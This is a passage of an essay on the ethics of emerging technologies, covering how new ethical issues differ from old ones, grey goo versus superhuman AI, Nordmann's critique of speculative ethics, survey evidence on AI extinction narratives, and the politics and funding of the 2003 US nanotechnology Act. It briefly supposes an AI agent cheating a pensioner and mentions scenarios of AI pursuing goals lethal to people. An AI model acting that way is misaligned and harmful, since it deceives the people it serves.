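Philosophers had the same argument earlier about computers. In 1985 Moor wrote that computers let people do new things, often with a "policy vacuum" about whether and how to do them. People may have to clear up a conceptual muddle before they can fill the vacuum. For example, before deciding who can own a program, they have to decide whether it is more like a text, an idea or a machine. In Moor's argument, a gap in the rules is enough to justify the work, even if it raises no new values. Lin's letter about nanotechnology also used the phrase "policy vacuums".

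In 1996, Walter Maner made the stronger claim that some ethical issues existed only because of computers. He thought the sign of such an issue was the failure to find a satisfactory analogy outside computing. "Theft" is an awkward word for copying a file, for example, because the owner still has the original, unlike the owner of a stolen car. But a critic could describe the same case as profiting unfairly from another person's work, which is a very old complaint, so the result of Maner's test also depends on how the issue is described.

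The argument has since moved to quantum technology, which uses effects such as superposition and entanglement for more sensitive sensors, more secure communications and computers that would solve certain problems much faster. Elija Perrier argued in 2021 that the unique features of quantum technology might raise unique ethical concerns. Luca Possati argued in 2023 that quantum computing needs new concepts and methods, and called the ethics of quantum technology more complex than that of AI.

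Shelley-Egan and De Jong disagree. They compared the debate about quantum technologies with the one about nanotechnology and concluded that quantum technologies are more likely to be "radical intensifiers" of familiar problems than to create new ones. For example, a quantum computer that could break today's encryption would increase an existing threat to security. They also found little discussion of whether quantum technology is desirable, and the emphasis on novelty seems to draw attention away from old questions like this. They accept that a real break with the past could require new ethical frameworks, and that novelty is a matter of interpretation and degree.

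If novelty is a matter of degree, people could argue indefinitely about whether broken encryption is a radical intensification of an old problem or a new one. Either way, a hospital would have to change its encryption before anyone can read its records. It might have to hurry, since a thief can copy encrypted records now and wait for a machine that can decode them.

Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argued in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that AI systems that act on people's behalf raise new questions about safety, relationships with machines and social coordination. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without people having to treat them as a separate kind of being. Their essay focuses more on policy than on moral philosophy, but it supports using familiar approaches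 to AI's harms.

Both could be right about different issues. If an AI agent cheats a pensioner, the wrong is an old one, but working out who is responsible may need new rules when one company made the model, another adapted it and a customer gave it the task. The moral status of AI systems is a better candidate for a new kind of issue, because it might add a new party to whom people owe something. Even this has precedents, as Swierstra notes that people have gradually extended moral concern to strangers, women, slaves and animals. The debate about animals also deals with minds that humans cannot observe directly, but it offers less help with a system that can be copied a thousand times. If the system has interests, it is unclear whether the copies together count for a thousand times as much as the original.

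### New issues and neglected ones

There is still a reasonable argument for giving novelty some weight. Hundreds of scholars may already study an old issue, so another grant might achieve more on a new issue that nobody has studied. Novelty is therefore a rough sign of neglect, which matters to a funder with a limited budget.

But old issues can be neglected too. In another letter replying to Keiper in The New Atlantis, the historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts gave the example of the microelectronics industry. It was more than fifty years old and responsible for 29 sites on the federal government's toxic clean-up programme in one Californian county, yet no group of professional ethicists had studied its effects. They hoped that research on nanotechnology would finally take up such problems. Keiper answered that pollution and the industry's other effects had been major policy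 concerns for years without full-time ethicists. To settle that disagreement, a funder would have to find out what earlier researchers and regulators had done, because the age of an issue doesn't show whether it has been neglected.

Novelty should therefore not decide whether an issue is on the list, but it should affect how people study it. Workers' exposure to nanotubes belongs on the list because it could make them seriously ill. Researchers studying it need to know how much they can borrow from work on asbestos. Toxicologists knew from that work to look at the length of the fibres, but not which of the many new kinds of nanotube would be dangerous.

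## Whether speculative harms belong on the list

"Grey goo" was new, but some people wanted to leave it off the list of nanotechnology's ethical issues, arguing that it would never happen. The strength of that argument depended partly on what they meant by "nanotechnology".

### Assemblers or materials

The engineer Eric Drexler made the word famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for *molecular assemblers*, hypothetical machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by moving reactive molecules into place. People feared a runaway accident because an assembler could also build another assembler. If a replicator weighed a trillionth of a gram and copied itself once an hour, then after 100 hours, or 100 doublings, the replicators would together weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. A shortage of energy or raw materials might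 stop them much sooner, but the arithmetic shows why a single escape seemed enough to cause a catastrophe.

Drexler also warned about thinking machines. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes a passage from his book that calls "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" basic threats to people and to life on Earth.

Baum was introducing an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckyballs and related molecules. The magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed the nanotechnology Act. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, and that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers,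 and that enzymes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and so could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler then compared his machines to a factory, in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without liquid. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

Neither Smalley nor Drexler had an experiment that could settle the matter, and both had something at stake. Smalley was a leading advocate of a national research programme and thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the programme. He accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler wanted a programme to develop molecular manufacturing, and wrote that failing to develop it would be like disarming unilaterally. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology*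 that publications such as this magazine reduced complex uncertainties to two polarised views, and that this influenced policy and research agendas.

Most of the funded research had little to do with assemblers. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, found only one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to build them, and reported that many scientists considered the idea science fiction. He cites another chemist, George Whitesides, alongside Smalley on the chemical objections. Khushf distinguishes three definitions of nanotechnology, which lead to different ethical questions:

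| Definition | What it covers | Questions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Drexler's assemblers | How can people prevent grey goo? How would the economy cope with unlimited production? |
| Anything between 1 and 100 nanometres | Catalysts, drugs, electronics, and arguably all of biology | Are products and workplaces safe? Are researchers honest? Does hype determine funding? |
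| The National Nanotechnology Initiative's middle way | Work that uses what is distinctive about the nanoscale | What should the field become, and how should the public take part? |

Khushf preferred the third. He thought that describing a young field always involves some decision about where it should go, so scientists could not define it first and consider values later.

Someone who adopts the second definition does not have to refute the grey goo scenario, because that definition excludes assemblers. This could be convenient for a promoter who had used the first definition to raise money. An article in The New Atlantis, written the year after the exchange, argued that politicians in Washington thought they were investing in Drexler's vision and not in "stain-free nano-pants". If so, Congress was not getting the technology it thought it was paying for, and its misunderstanding would help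 to explain why the Act addresses self-replicating machines.

Drexler soon played down grey goo. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that small factories could make molecular products without self-replicating machines, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Anyone who had dismissed grey goo by excluding assemblers from the definition of nanotechnology had also dismissed a possible arms race in these weapons, perhaps without considering it.

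### The "if and then" argument

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) made the best-known case against discussing such possibilities. He was writing mainly about human enhancement, such as brain implants and greatly extended lifespans, and he criticised both opponents and promoters for talking as if these technologies were on their way. He thought the same mistake occurred throughout nanoethics.

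In one of Nordmann's examples, someone reasonably says that if medicine could ever conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. This can be true even if the treatment is impossible. The speaker then offers a reason to think that such a future is coming, often a trend on a graph. Next, the speaker drops the "if" and accuses anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in murder. People now have to answer the accusation, and because Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, he sees this as taking time away from problems that already exist.

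The trends can rest on very little data. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through concentration. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements cannot show whether the speed would keep rising by the same amount each year or by the same proportion. In the first case, patients would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while in the second they would have overtaken ordinary speech by about 2013.

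Meanwhile, Nordmann thought, ethicists were paying too little attention to deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes that can relieve tremors or severe depression as soon as they are switched on. The technique already affected patients' moods, and it raised the prospect of one person controlling another remotely.

Nordmann also accused futurists of reversing the burden of proof, and one of his examples was AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as if it made the two possibilities equally likely. This is a fair complaint about the reasoning, since the same argument could be made for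 time travel. But the possibility doesn't need even odds to be worth considering, which is all Bostrom concluded. Twenty years later, it looks much less remote than Nordmann assumed.

Nordmann contrasted this speculation with the response to climate change. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He accepted discussion of imagined technologies in two cases. Philosophers could use them as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistook these for forecasts, and anyone could question a vision behind research that was already funded.

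Two years later, *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) made the point in response to a book on nanoethics, whose editors had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with their time. They proposed two remedies. The first was to check whether promises and fears are plausible before discussing their ethics, and to hold people to account for exaggeration. For example, a cheap sensor that collects more data about a patient does not improve diagnosis unless doctors know which measurements indicate a disease. The second was to study particular nanotechnologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller computer chips, because "nanotechnology" in general is too vague to assess.

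### The case for speculating anyway

Checking plausibility takes time, and a technology may become harder to change in the meantime. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, people can still redirect a technology but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, companies and users depend on it. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) recounts that several philosophers therefore defended the study of possible futures. One was Rebecca Roache, who argued in 2008 that limiting ethical debate to current technology would leave scientific progress without guidance. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, which could include preparing for something unlikely but terrible.

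Nordmann's example of climate change arguably supports her. Scientists had reason to check carefully whether the planet was warming because someone had already imagined the harm a warmer planet could cause, before anyone had established that this harm was likely.

Grunwald took a position between the two. He accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. But he denied that it was applied ethics, and called it "explorative philosophy" instead. The label could affect funding, because an agency that pays only for applied ethics could use his distinction to exclude work on grey goo, while another might fund philosophers to do it.

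Grunwald also thought that people could assess the visions themselves, because the visions exist now even if the technology doesn't. People could ask who is promoting a molecular factory, what evidence there is that it would work, and who would own it. Nordmann recommended this kind of assessment too, citing Grunwald's work. The two still disagreed about how far to go in working out the consequences of a technology that nobody has shown to be possible.

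### Matching the method to the technology

De Jong proposes that the right kind of ethics depends on how far a technology has developed. She starts from *technology readiness levels*, a scale that NASA devised and the European Commission uses in a nine-level version, and distinguishes two approaches to ethics. *Outcomes-oriented* ethics assesses what a technology would do to people, while *meaning-oriented* ethics examines the promises and assumptions behind it, including who makes the promises and who would have to live with the results. She builds on this with a scale of *ethics readiness*, which indicates how detailed an ethical analysis a technology can support.

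| Technology readiness | State of the technology | Suitable ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Basic research, up to a proof of concept | Mainly meaning-oriented |
| 4 to 6 | Testing and prototypes | Both |
| 7 to 9 | Demonstration in real conditions, then the market | Mainly outcomes-oriented |

Applying the scale to quantum technologies would change what ethicists focus on. De Jong puts quantum computing and communication at levels 1 to 3, and quantum sensing at the middle or high levels. On her scheme, ethicists should study the effects of sensors in detail but mostly examine the visions behind quantum computers. She finds that they instead tend to discuss the possible impacts of computers and relatively neglect sensors.

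However, she accepts that a severe enough consequence may justify looking at outcomes early, as long as expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported. For example, organisations are already replacing encryption that a future quantum computer might break. She leaves the exact conditions for this exception to further research. This is a large gap, because people who worry about grey goo or superhuman AI would all claim the exception. The levels are good for organising less urgent cases, but they provide no way to judge when a danger is serious enough to set the levels aside.

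AI is also hard to place on the scale. A chatbot on sale to the public is at level 9, while a much more capable successor may exist only as a plan. Since the successor may use many of the same methods, tests of the current chatbot can provide some evidence about it. In nanotechnology, by contrast, testing sunscreen in 2003 could not provide evidence about assemblers.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

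Nordmann's worry about scarce attention came up again in the debate over AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that *Nature*'s editors overlooked the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He adds that some leading AI scientists were worried, and that *Nature* had not assembled comparable expertise to show that they were wrong. He also asks why people could not care about both kinds of risk.

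Whether speculative harms distract people from present ones is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online survey experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The researchers assigned some participants to read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. If talk of extinction distracts people, the group that read about it should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

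| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of tests.

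Only one of the results suggests that existential threats distract people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it shouldn't be ignored, but the drop did not recur in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a large effect unlikely. In every group, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

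This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and the participants came from a paid survey website. More importantly, people filling in a rating scale can give every problem a high score, whereas newspapers have limited space and funders have limited money. The researchers also collected some rankings, but the test in their article uses ratings. Nordmann was worried about how ethicists spend their time, and testing that would require tracking grants, publications and parliamentary hearings.

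In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and calls the claim of distraction simply untrue. The experiments don't justify rejecting the claim for institutions.

Both sides may also overestimate how much public attention there is to divert. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about closer harms such as losing their jobs. Officials and donors might still respond differently from the public.

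### From a clause to a proposed ban

The 2003 nanotechnology Act listed superhuman AI as a "societal concern", but scholars of nanotechnology gave it little attention. Lewenstein's survey of issues left it out, and Nordmann used it as an example of what ethicists should not discuss.

The debate became much more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. Price notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

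Many people still considered the danger speculative. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examined two publications from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traced both to the same chain of ideas, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and pursues goals that are lethal to people.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI", published in *Reason* in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The 2003 Act only called for people to consider superhuman AI while nanotechnology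 was developing.

Definitions also affect how speculative harms are treated. Smalley's allies could exclude grey goo by defining nanotechnology as materials and devices. The 2026 bill's list of precursor traits determines whether a law against a future danger also bans products people already use.

### Sorting grey goo from advanced AI in 2003

A funder in 2003 who wanted to take one of these two dangers seriously and set the other aside would have needed a rule based on something other than severity, because either danger could in theory kill everyone.

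Price's rule would not have narrowed the choice much either. He suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With a threshold that low, it would have been hard to exclude either danger, or much else, since anyone can invent a disaster big enough to outweigh its improbability. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny and that judging them requires experts. But in 2003 a funder would probably have struggled to find estimates that specialists took seriously.

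Still, there was some reason to think grey goo the less likely of the two. Smalley had argued that free-living replicators that depended on water would share many of the limits of living things, and that any that did not would need a chemistry nobody had worked out. Some philosophers had argued that machines could never really think, but a machine might outperform people whether or not it does.

The clearest difference between nanotechnology and AI was in people's incentives. Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that someone could build a dangerous replicator only "with great difficulty and little incentive", because a factory that stays in one place would be more useful. But a more capable AI system is usually worth more to its owner, so companies had a reason to keep improving such systems even if none of them wanted a disaster. Asking whether people have an incentive to build the dangerous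 version would have been a fairly good test in 2003. Drexler's letters to Smalley already described factories without roaming replicators, and one can investigate incentives without knowing exactly how a technology will work. The test also resembles Nordmann's advice to look at the visions behind research that is already funded.

When to start preparing for a danger depends partly on how long the preparation takes. If the danger may be 30 years away, a funder can wait if preparing takes 5 years, but not if it takes 40. A ban on dangerous replicators might have been fairly quick to introduce while only one company was trying to build assemblers. It was much less clear how long it would take to learn to control a machine more intelligent than its makers.

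Grey goo might even have ranked above AI on tractability, meaning how much good extra work would do. The Foresight Institute had already published guidelines for developing molecular nanotechnology safely, and chemists could have examined Drexler's proposals. AI researchers in 2003 could not test the kind of systems that later caused concern. A funder who ranked dangers only by tractability might therefore have picked the wrong one.

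Probability, judged largely by who has a reason to build the thing, would have been the most useful way to tell the two apart. But no one can estimate a danger's probability until someone has investigated it, and severity matters in deciding whether to investigate. The investigation need not be expensive. One percent of the nanotechnology programme's first-year request for ethics and workforce training would have been $280,000, enough for a small group to review the evidence every year. Nordmann's point about scarce attention is a good reason to keep that share small until the evidence improves, but not a good reason to spend nothing.

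Congress addressed Drexler's idea in the 2003 Act by requiring a study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. It did not order a similar study of superhuman AI.

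## Who set the list for nanotechnology and what was studied as a result

The 2003 nanotechnology Act mentions superhuman AI because one member of Congress was worried about it. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, explain how this happened, drawing partly on conversations with the staff who drafted the law. Science bills usually pass Congress by unanimous consent, without debate or a formal vote, so any one member can block a bill and the drafters have to accommodate individuals. A Democratic representative got the clause on citizens' panels and consensus conferences in exchange for her support, although Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed it. Senate staff wanted a national research centre partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, could win it.

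A list drawn up this way could still influence research for years if funding agencies copied it into their calls for proposals. It could also have little effect, since researchers, regulators and companies had their own reasons for studying some issues and ignoring others. Finding out which happened requires comparing the lists with what people later studied and funded.

### What the phrase meant to each group

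In 2004 Schummer looked at how Americans used the phrase "societal and ethical implications of nanotechnology". Different groups meant very different things by it, and each meaning suited the group's own interests.

| Group | What "implications" meant | Why the meaning suited them |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientists and engineers | Applications, up to a new industrial revolution | They had to justify their grants |
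| Toxicologists and environmental scientists | Risks to health and the environment | This was their own subject |
| Policy makers and science managers | Economic gains, and public fears that might get in the way | They had to justify the spending |
| Business | A large new market | They wanted investors |
| Transhumanists, who want technology to free people from limits such as ageing | Salvation or extinction | Nanotechnology was the means to their goal |
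| Social scientists and philosophers | How technology and society affect each other | It offered a case study, and grants |

A politician could therefore offer money for research on "implications" and please everyone, although they did not agree on what the research was for.

The groups also relied on one another's authority. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had forecast a market worth $1 trillion within 10 to 12 years, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch cited this forecast when it launched an index of nanotechnology shares. One venture capital firm boasted of having been "the first to recommend following government funding". Schummer found it puzzling that a bank would treat a science funder as an authority on business.

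He also examined media coverage by sorting all 160 articles that the news website Topix.net had filed under "nanotechnology" between December 2003 and June 2004. Of these, 71.9 percent were about money, mostly company news but also government funding and research grants. Only 11.9 percent reported actual research, and eight articles (5.0 percent) dealt with ethical, legal or societal concerns. Three events prompted all eight: a study of buckyballs harming fish, a study of nanoparticles passing from a pregnant rat to its fetus, and a report by the reinsurer Swiss Re on insuring nanotechnology companies.

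Schummer's assumption that coverage roughly matched what the public cared about is doubtful. Business magazines supplied 30 percent of the articles, and general newspapers mostly put nanotechnology in their business pages, so the stories would have been about money regardless of what other readers wanted to know. The count is better evidence of what it took for a concern to become news. Journalists could cover toxicologists' results or an insurer's report, but an unfair way of choosing research priorities does not produce an event for them to cover.

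Finally, Schummer judged how much each group had influenced the others' ideas. He concluded that science fiction writers, visionary software engineers, transhumanists and business people led the debate, and that social scientists had made almost no difference to it. These ratings are his own judgements, and he called them preliminary. He expected the leading groups to push the debate further towards grand visions.

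### Scholars who arrived late

Social scientists had little influence partly because they had paid little attention to nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz searched the indexes of social science and humanities journals and found little if any interest in it during the 1990s. Other people had been discussing its effects on society for years. At least 37 science fiction novels published between 1985 and 2000 depicted futures with nanotechnology. The campaigners who later became the ETC Group were asking who would benefit from it and whether it would harm health or the environment.

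Bennett and Sarewitz concluded that federal funding had created the academic field. They estimated that NSF spent about $10 million on social research, broadly defined, between 2001 and 2004, less than 0.4 percent of the roughly $2.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology as a whole. But the first year's budget request alone had included $28 million for ethics, law, social research and workforce training.

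The timing fits their conclusion, but scholars may have responded to publicity as much as to grants. Mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000, the year of Bill Joy's article and the launch of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), and passed 1,750 in 2003. The offer of grants wasn't enough by itself, since NSF received few proposals in the first year.

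Bennett and Sarewitz make a similar but weaker inference about the natural sciences. The number of scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, which they think was most likely a response to funders. But NSF's first programme for nanoscale research began in 1991 with about $6 million, which seems too little to produce 1,300 extra papers within a year. Scientists may have relabelled work they were already doing, or the way the index recorded papers may have changed.

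### What members of the public raised

Legislators, scientists and scholars had mostly drawn up their lists without asking the public. The DEEPEN project (Deepening Ethical Engagement and Participation with Emerging Nanotechnologies), which the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2009, did ask. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) describes the project's ten discussion groups, six in Britain and four in Portugal. The British groups had six to eight members each and included one of churchgoers, one of student environmentalists, and one of men who were confident supporters of technology.

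Each group spent an evening discussing nanotechnology and then joined another group for a Saturday workshop, where participants acted out futures in which nanotechnology had become reality. The researchers took this technique partly from the Brazilian dramatist Augusto Boal. They hoped acting would bring out moral reactions that people find hard to express as arguments.

The researchers found five old stories underlying what people said:

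- *Be careful what you wish for.* Getting exactly what you want may be bad for you. For example, a nanotechnological remedy for global warming might let people go on consuming in ways that cannot last.
- *Opening Pandora's box.* Attempts at perfect control may end in disaster.
- *Messing with nature.* People should not lightly cross boundaries such as the one between living and non-living things.
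- *Kept in the dark.* Ordinary people do not know who is making the decisions, and cannot affect them.
- *The rich get richer and the poor get poorer.* Even a technology meant to help everyone will mainly benefit people who are already powerful.

Experts had already listed inequality, dangerous particles and the boundary between natural and artificial. They had paid less attention to the first story, in which the technology causes problems because it works as promised. The participants were also more worried about society heading in the wrong direction than about nanoparticles harming them personally, which is the only one of the two worries that a toxicologist can address.

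Power, which Lewenstein sees as what social and ethical issues have in common, was an important part of what these people cared about, but not all of it. The last two stories are about power. The first three are about desire, recklessness and respect for nature, and people could tell them even about a society in which everybody had an equal say. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who analysed the results for the project, divided the stories the same way, calling the first three a single "ancient" story and the last two a "modern" one about alienation and exploitation.

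The groups were not a representative sample, because the researchers chose many participants for their existing commitments, for instance to environmental or patients' organisations. They also showed the groups material about the visions surrounding nanotechnology, which may have encouraged people to think about large changes rather than everyday products such as sunscreen. The five stories show what some people said when they had a whole day to talk, but not how common each worry was.

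DEEPEN also interviewed scientists and people in industry. Davies and colleagues found that both groups generally saw further development of nanotechnology as plainly good and ethics as something that slowed progress. Scientists tended to say that other people should deal with the wider effects of their work, but wanted credit for the beneficial ones. People in industry described responsible innovation as something their companies already did ("part of our DNA", one said). Researchers who think ethics is someone else's job have little reason to add to the list of issues, even though they often know most about what is happening in the laboratory.

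### Ethics without a decision

The philosophers in the project, Arianna Ferrari and Alfred Nordmann, criticised the whole practice of collecting concerns. They described a trend they called *ethicalisation*, in which people turn conflicts over a technology into questions of ethics. More people can then join in, but the conflict loses its political character. It moves from elected representatives to ethics committees, expert commissions and citizens' panels, whose conclusions are open to interpretation and may not affect any decision. Industry, campaigners and governments can all agree that safety and trust matter, and they can keep talking indefinitely because none of them has to lose.

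Suppose a panel discusses antibacterial silver in consumer products, one of the subjects Davies and colleagues suggest for a more concrete debate. A manufacturer can agree that sustainability is important if the panel only has to list concerns. But if a regulator will use the panel's answer to decide whether to restrict the silver, the manufacturer may lose sales and has to argue openly for its interests.

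The American definition of responsible development illustrates Ferrari and Nordmann's worry. *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the NNI, defined responsible development as balancing efforts to maximise nanotechnology's benefits and minimise its harms, with a commitment to meeting "the most pressing human and societal needs". Davies and colleagues asked who decides which needs are most pressing. They also objected that the definition is based only on consequences and leaves out duties and rights.

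Returning issues to politics would not guarantee a better list. Elected politicians wrote the 2003 Act, and their bargaining put superhuman AI on the list, while toxicity was missing from the six study topics. An advantage of politics is that voters can find out who made a decision and remove them from office, but this does not mean politicians will notice the right problems.

Clare Shelley-Egan, who carried out some of the DEEPEN research on scientists and industry, has since applied the criticism to quantum technology in *The Risk of Ethicalisation in Ethical Engagement with Quantum Technologies* (2025). She notes that by August 2023 at least 32 countries had a national quantum initiative or strategy, and that "quantum for good" was becoming a slogan. She warns that a research programme can misuse its ethicists by asking for their advice and ignoring it, or by treating the existence of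 the advice as proof that it has dealt with the ethical issues.

Shelley-Egan recommends that people start from what goes into the technology, such as funding priorities, and identify who is promoting each vision, rather than assume that everyone will benefit. She also thinks ethicists should admit their own interests, including their need for grants, and be willing to argue with the scientists they work with. This could be risky for them, since in the genome project a dispute over independence ended with the head of the ethics group resigning. Her warning is based on earlier technologies, not on findings about quantum research, where such habits may still be avoidable.

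### What became of the six topics

Congress required the National Research Council to review the NNI every three years and named six topics for a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines, the enhancement of human intelligence and AI. The Council's 2006 review has a chapter on responsible development, but its main text discusses none of the six topics. The closest it comes to AI is a remark that nanotechnology was converging with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, each of which has its own ethical issues.

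Most of the chapter is about environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, and it covers toxicity studies, worker safety, chemical regulation and technical standards. Its only recommendation is to expand EHS research. In a short section on ethical and social issues, the committee wrote that these "were not a central issue" for its deliberations. It added that ethical considerations specific to nanotechnology had not yet become clear, although it had heard concerns from ethicists at its workshops and included examples in an appendix.

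The same section criticises people for treating ethics and research as separate, and calls for social scientists to work with chemists and toxicologists. It also describes a 2005 study of people in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane who had read about nanotechnology and how the government regulates it. They wanted a say in decisions, distrusted voluntary safety standards, and believed that political pressure was weakening the regulators. The committee concluded that scientists, officials and the public needed to work together on ethical and social impacts, but its recommendation called only for safety research.

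Self-replication might have come up in another chapter, on whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. Congress had ordered that study separately, apparently with Drexler's assemblers in mind. The National Research Council committee used a much broader definition of self-assembly, which included water molecules forming ice crystals. By that definition, self-assembly was obviously feasible, because manufacturers were already using it to make materials and simple devices. To its credit, the committee went on to the harder question of whether factories could build complex objects molecule by molecule.

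Its main technical point was that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a flawless product falls as the number of parts grows. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an average of one error per million steps, an object that takes 10,000 steps will be perfect 99 percent of the time, one that takes a million steps 37 percent of the time, and one that takes ten million steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. A factory would need some way to find and remove errors, as living cells do.

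This calculation would help someone judge how hard it would be to build a self-copying machine. But Congress had also asked about the release of such machines into nature, which a study of manufacturing does not cover.

### Where the money went

Funding was divided more evenly than the chapter between EHS and ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). For the 2006 fiscal year, the review puts EHS at 3.7 percent of the NNI budget and ELSI research at 4 percent. At a workshop reported by the National Research Council, the director of the NNI's coordination office gave the amounts as $38.5 million for EHS and $42.6 million for ethical and legal issues and public communication.

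The second figure therefore covered more than research on ethics. NSF had been spending an average of about $2.5 million a year on broadly defined social research, and its 2004 call offered about $2.6 million a year for a new national centre. It eventually funded two centres, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Even with both included, much of the $42.6 million probably went on education and public communication. The government almost certainly did not spend more on ethical and social questions than on toxicology, although the percentages alone suggest that it spent slightly more.

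The EHS figure also depended on how the President's science advisers defined such research. They counted only work with the "primary purpose" of understanding and dealing with nanotechnology's possible risks to health and the environment. Testing a cancer drug's particles for side effects while developing the drug would not count, because the work's main purpose was treatment. The 65 grants, worth over $22 million, that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had awarded for using nanotechnology to protect the environment would not count either. This rule makes it harder for an agency to present ordinary research as safety research, but it also leaves out some studies that provide information about hazards.

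The figures are approximate. An EPA official told the same workshop that EHS received 2 to 3 percent of the budget, not 3.7 percent. The National Research Council complained that agencies did not track or report their nanotechnology spending consistently.

The difference is clearer in the NNI's plan for 2009. The amount for EHS had doubled to $76.4 million, while the amount for education, outreach and all research on societal questions had fallen slightly. The categories may not match exactly, but a change in definitions would have to be very large to explain this difference.

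Counts of publications are less helpful for comparing the two kinds of research. The 2006 review mentions 101 government-funded projects in one international database, 165 articles in a second and 98 reports in a third. But these databases collected work on nanomaterials and their health and environmental effects, so they cannot show how much people were writing about fairness or privacy. Bennett and Sarewitz checked the references in a February 2004 journal issue on nanotechnology's social implications and found that its six articles had little earlier literature to cite. This is good evidence that the field started late, but it does not show which topics researchers later favoured.

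### Did the early definitions steer the research?

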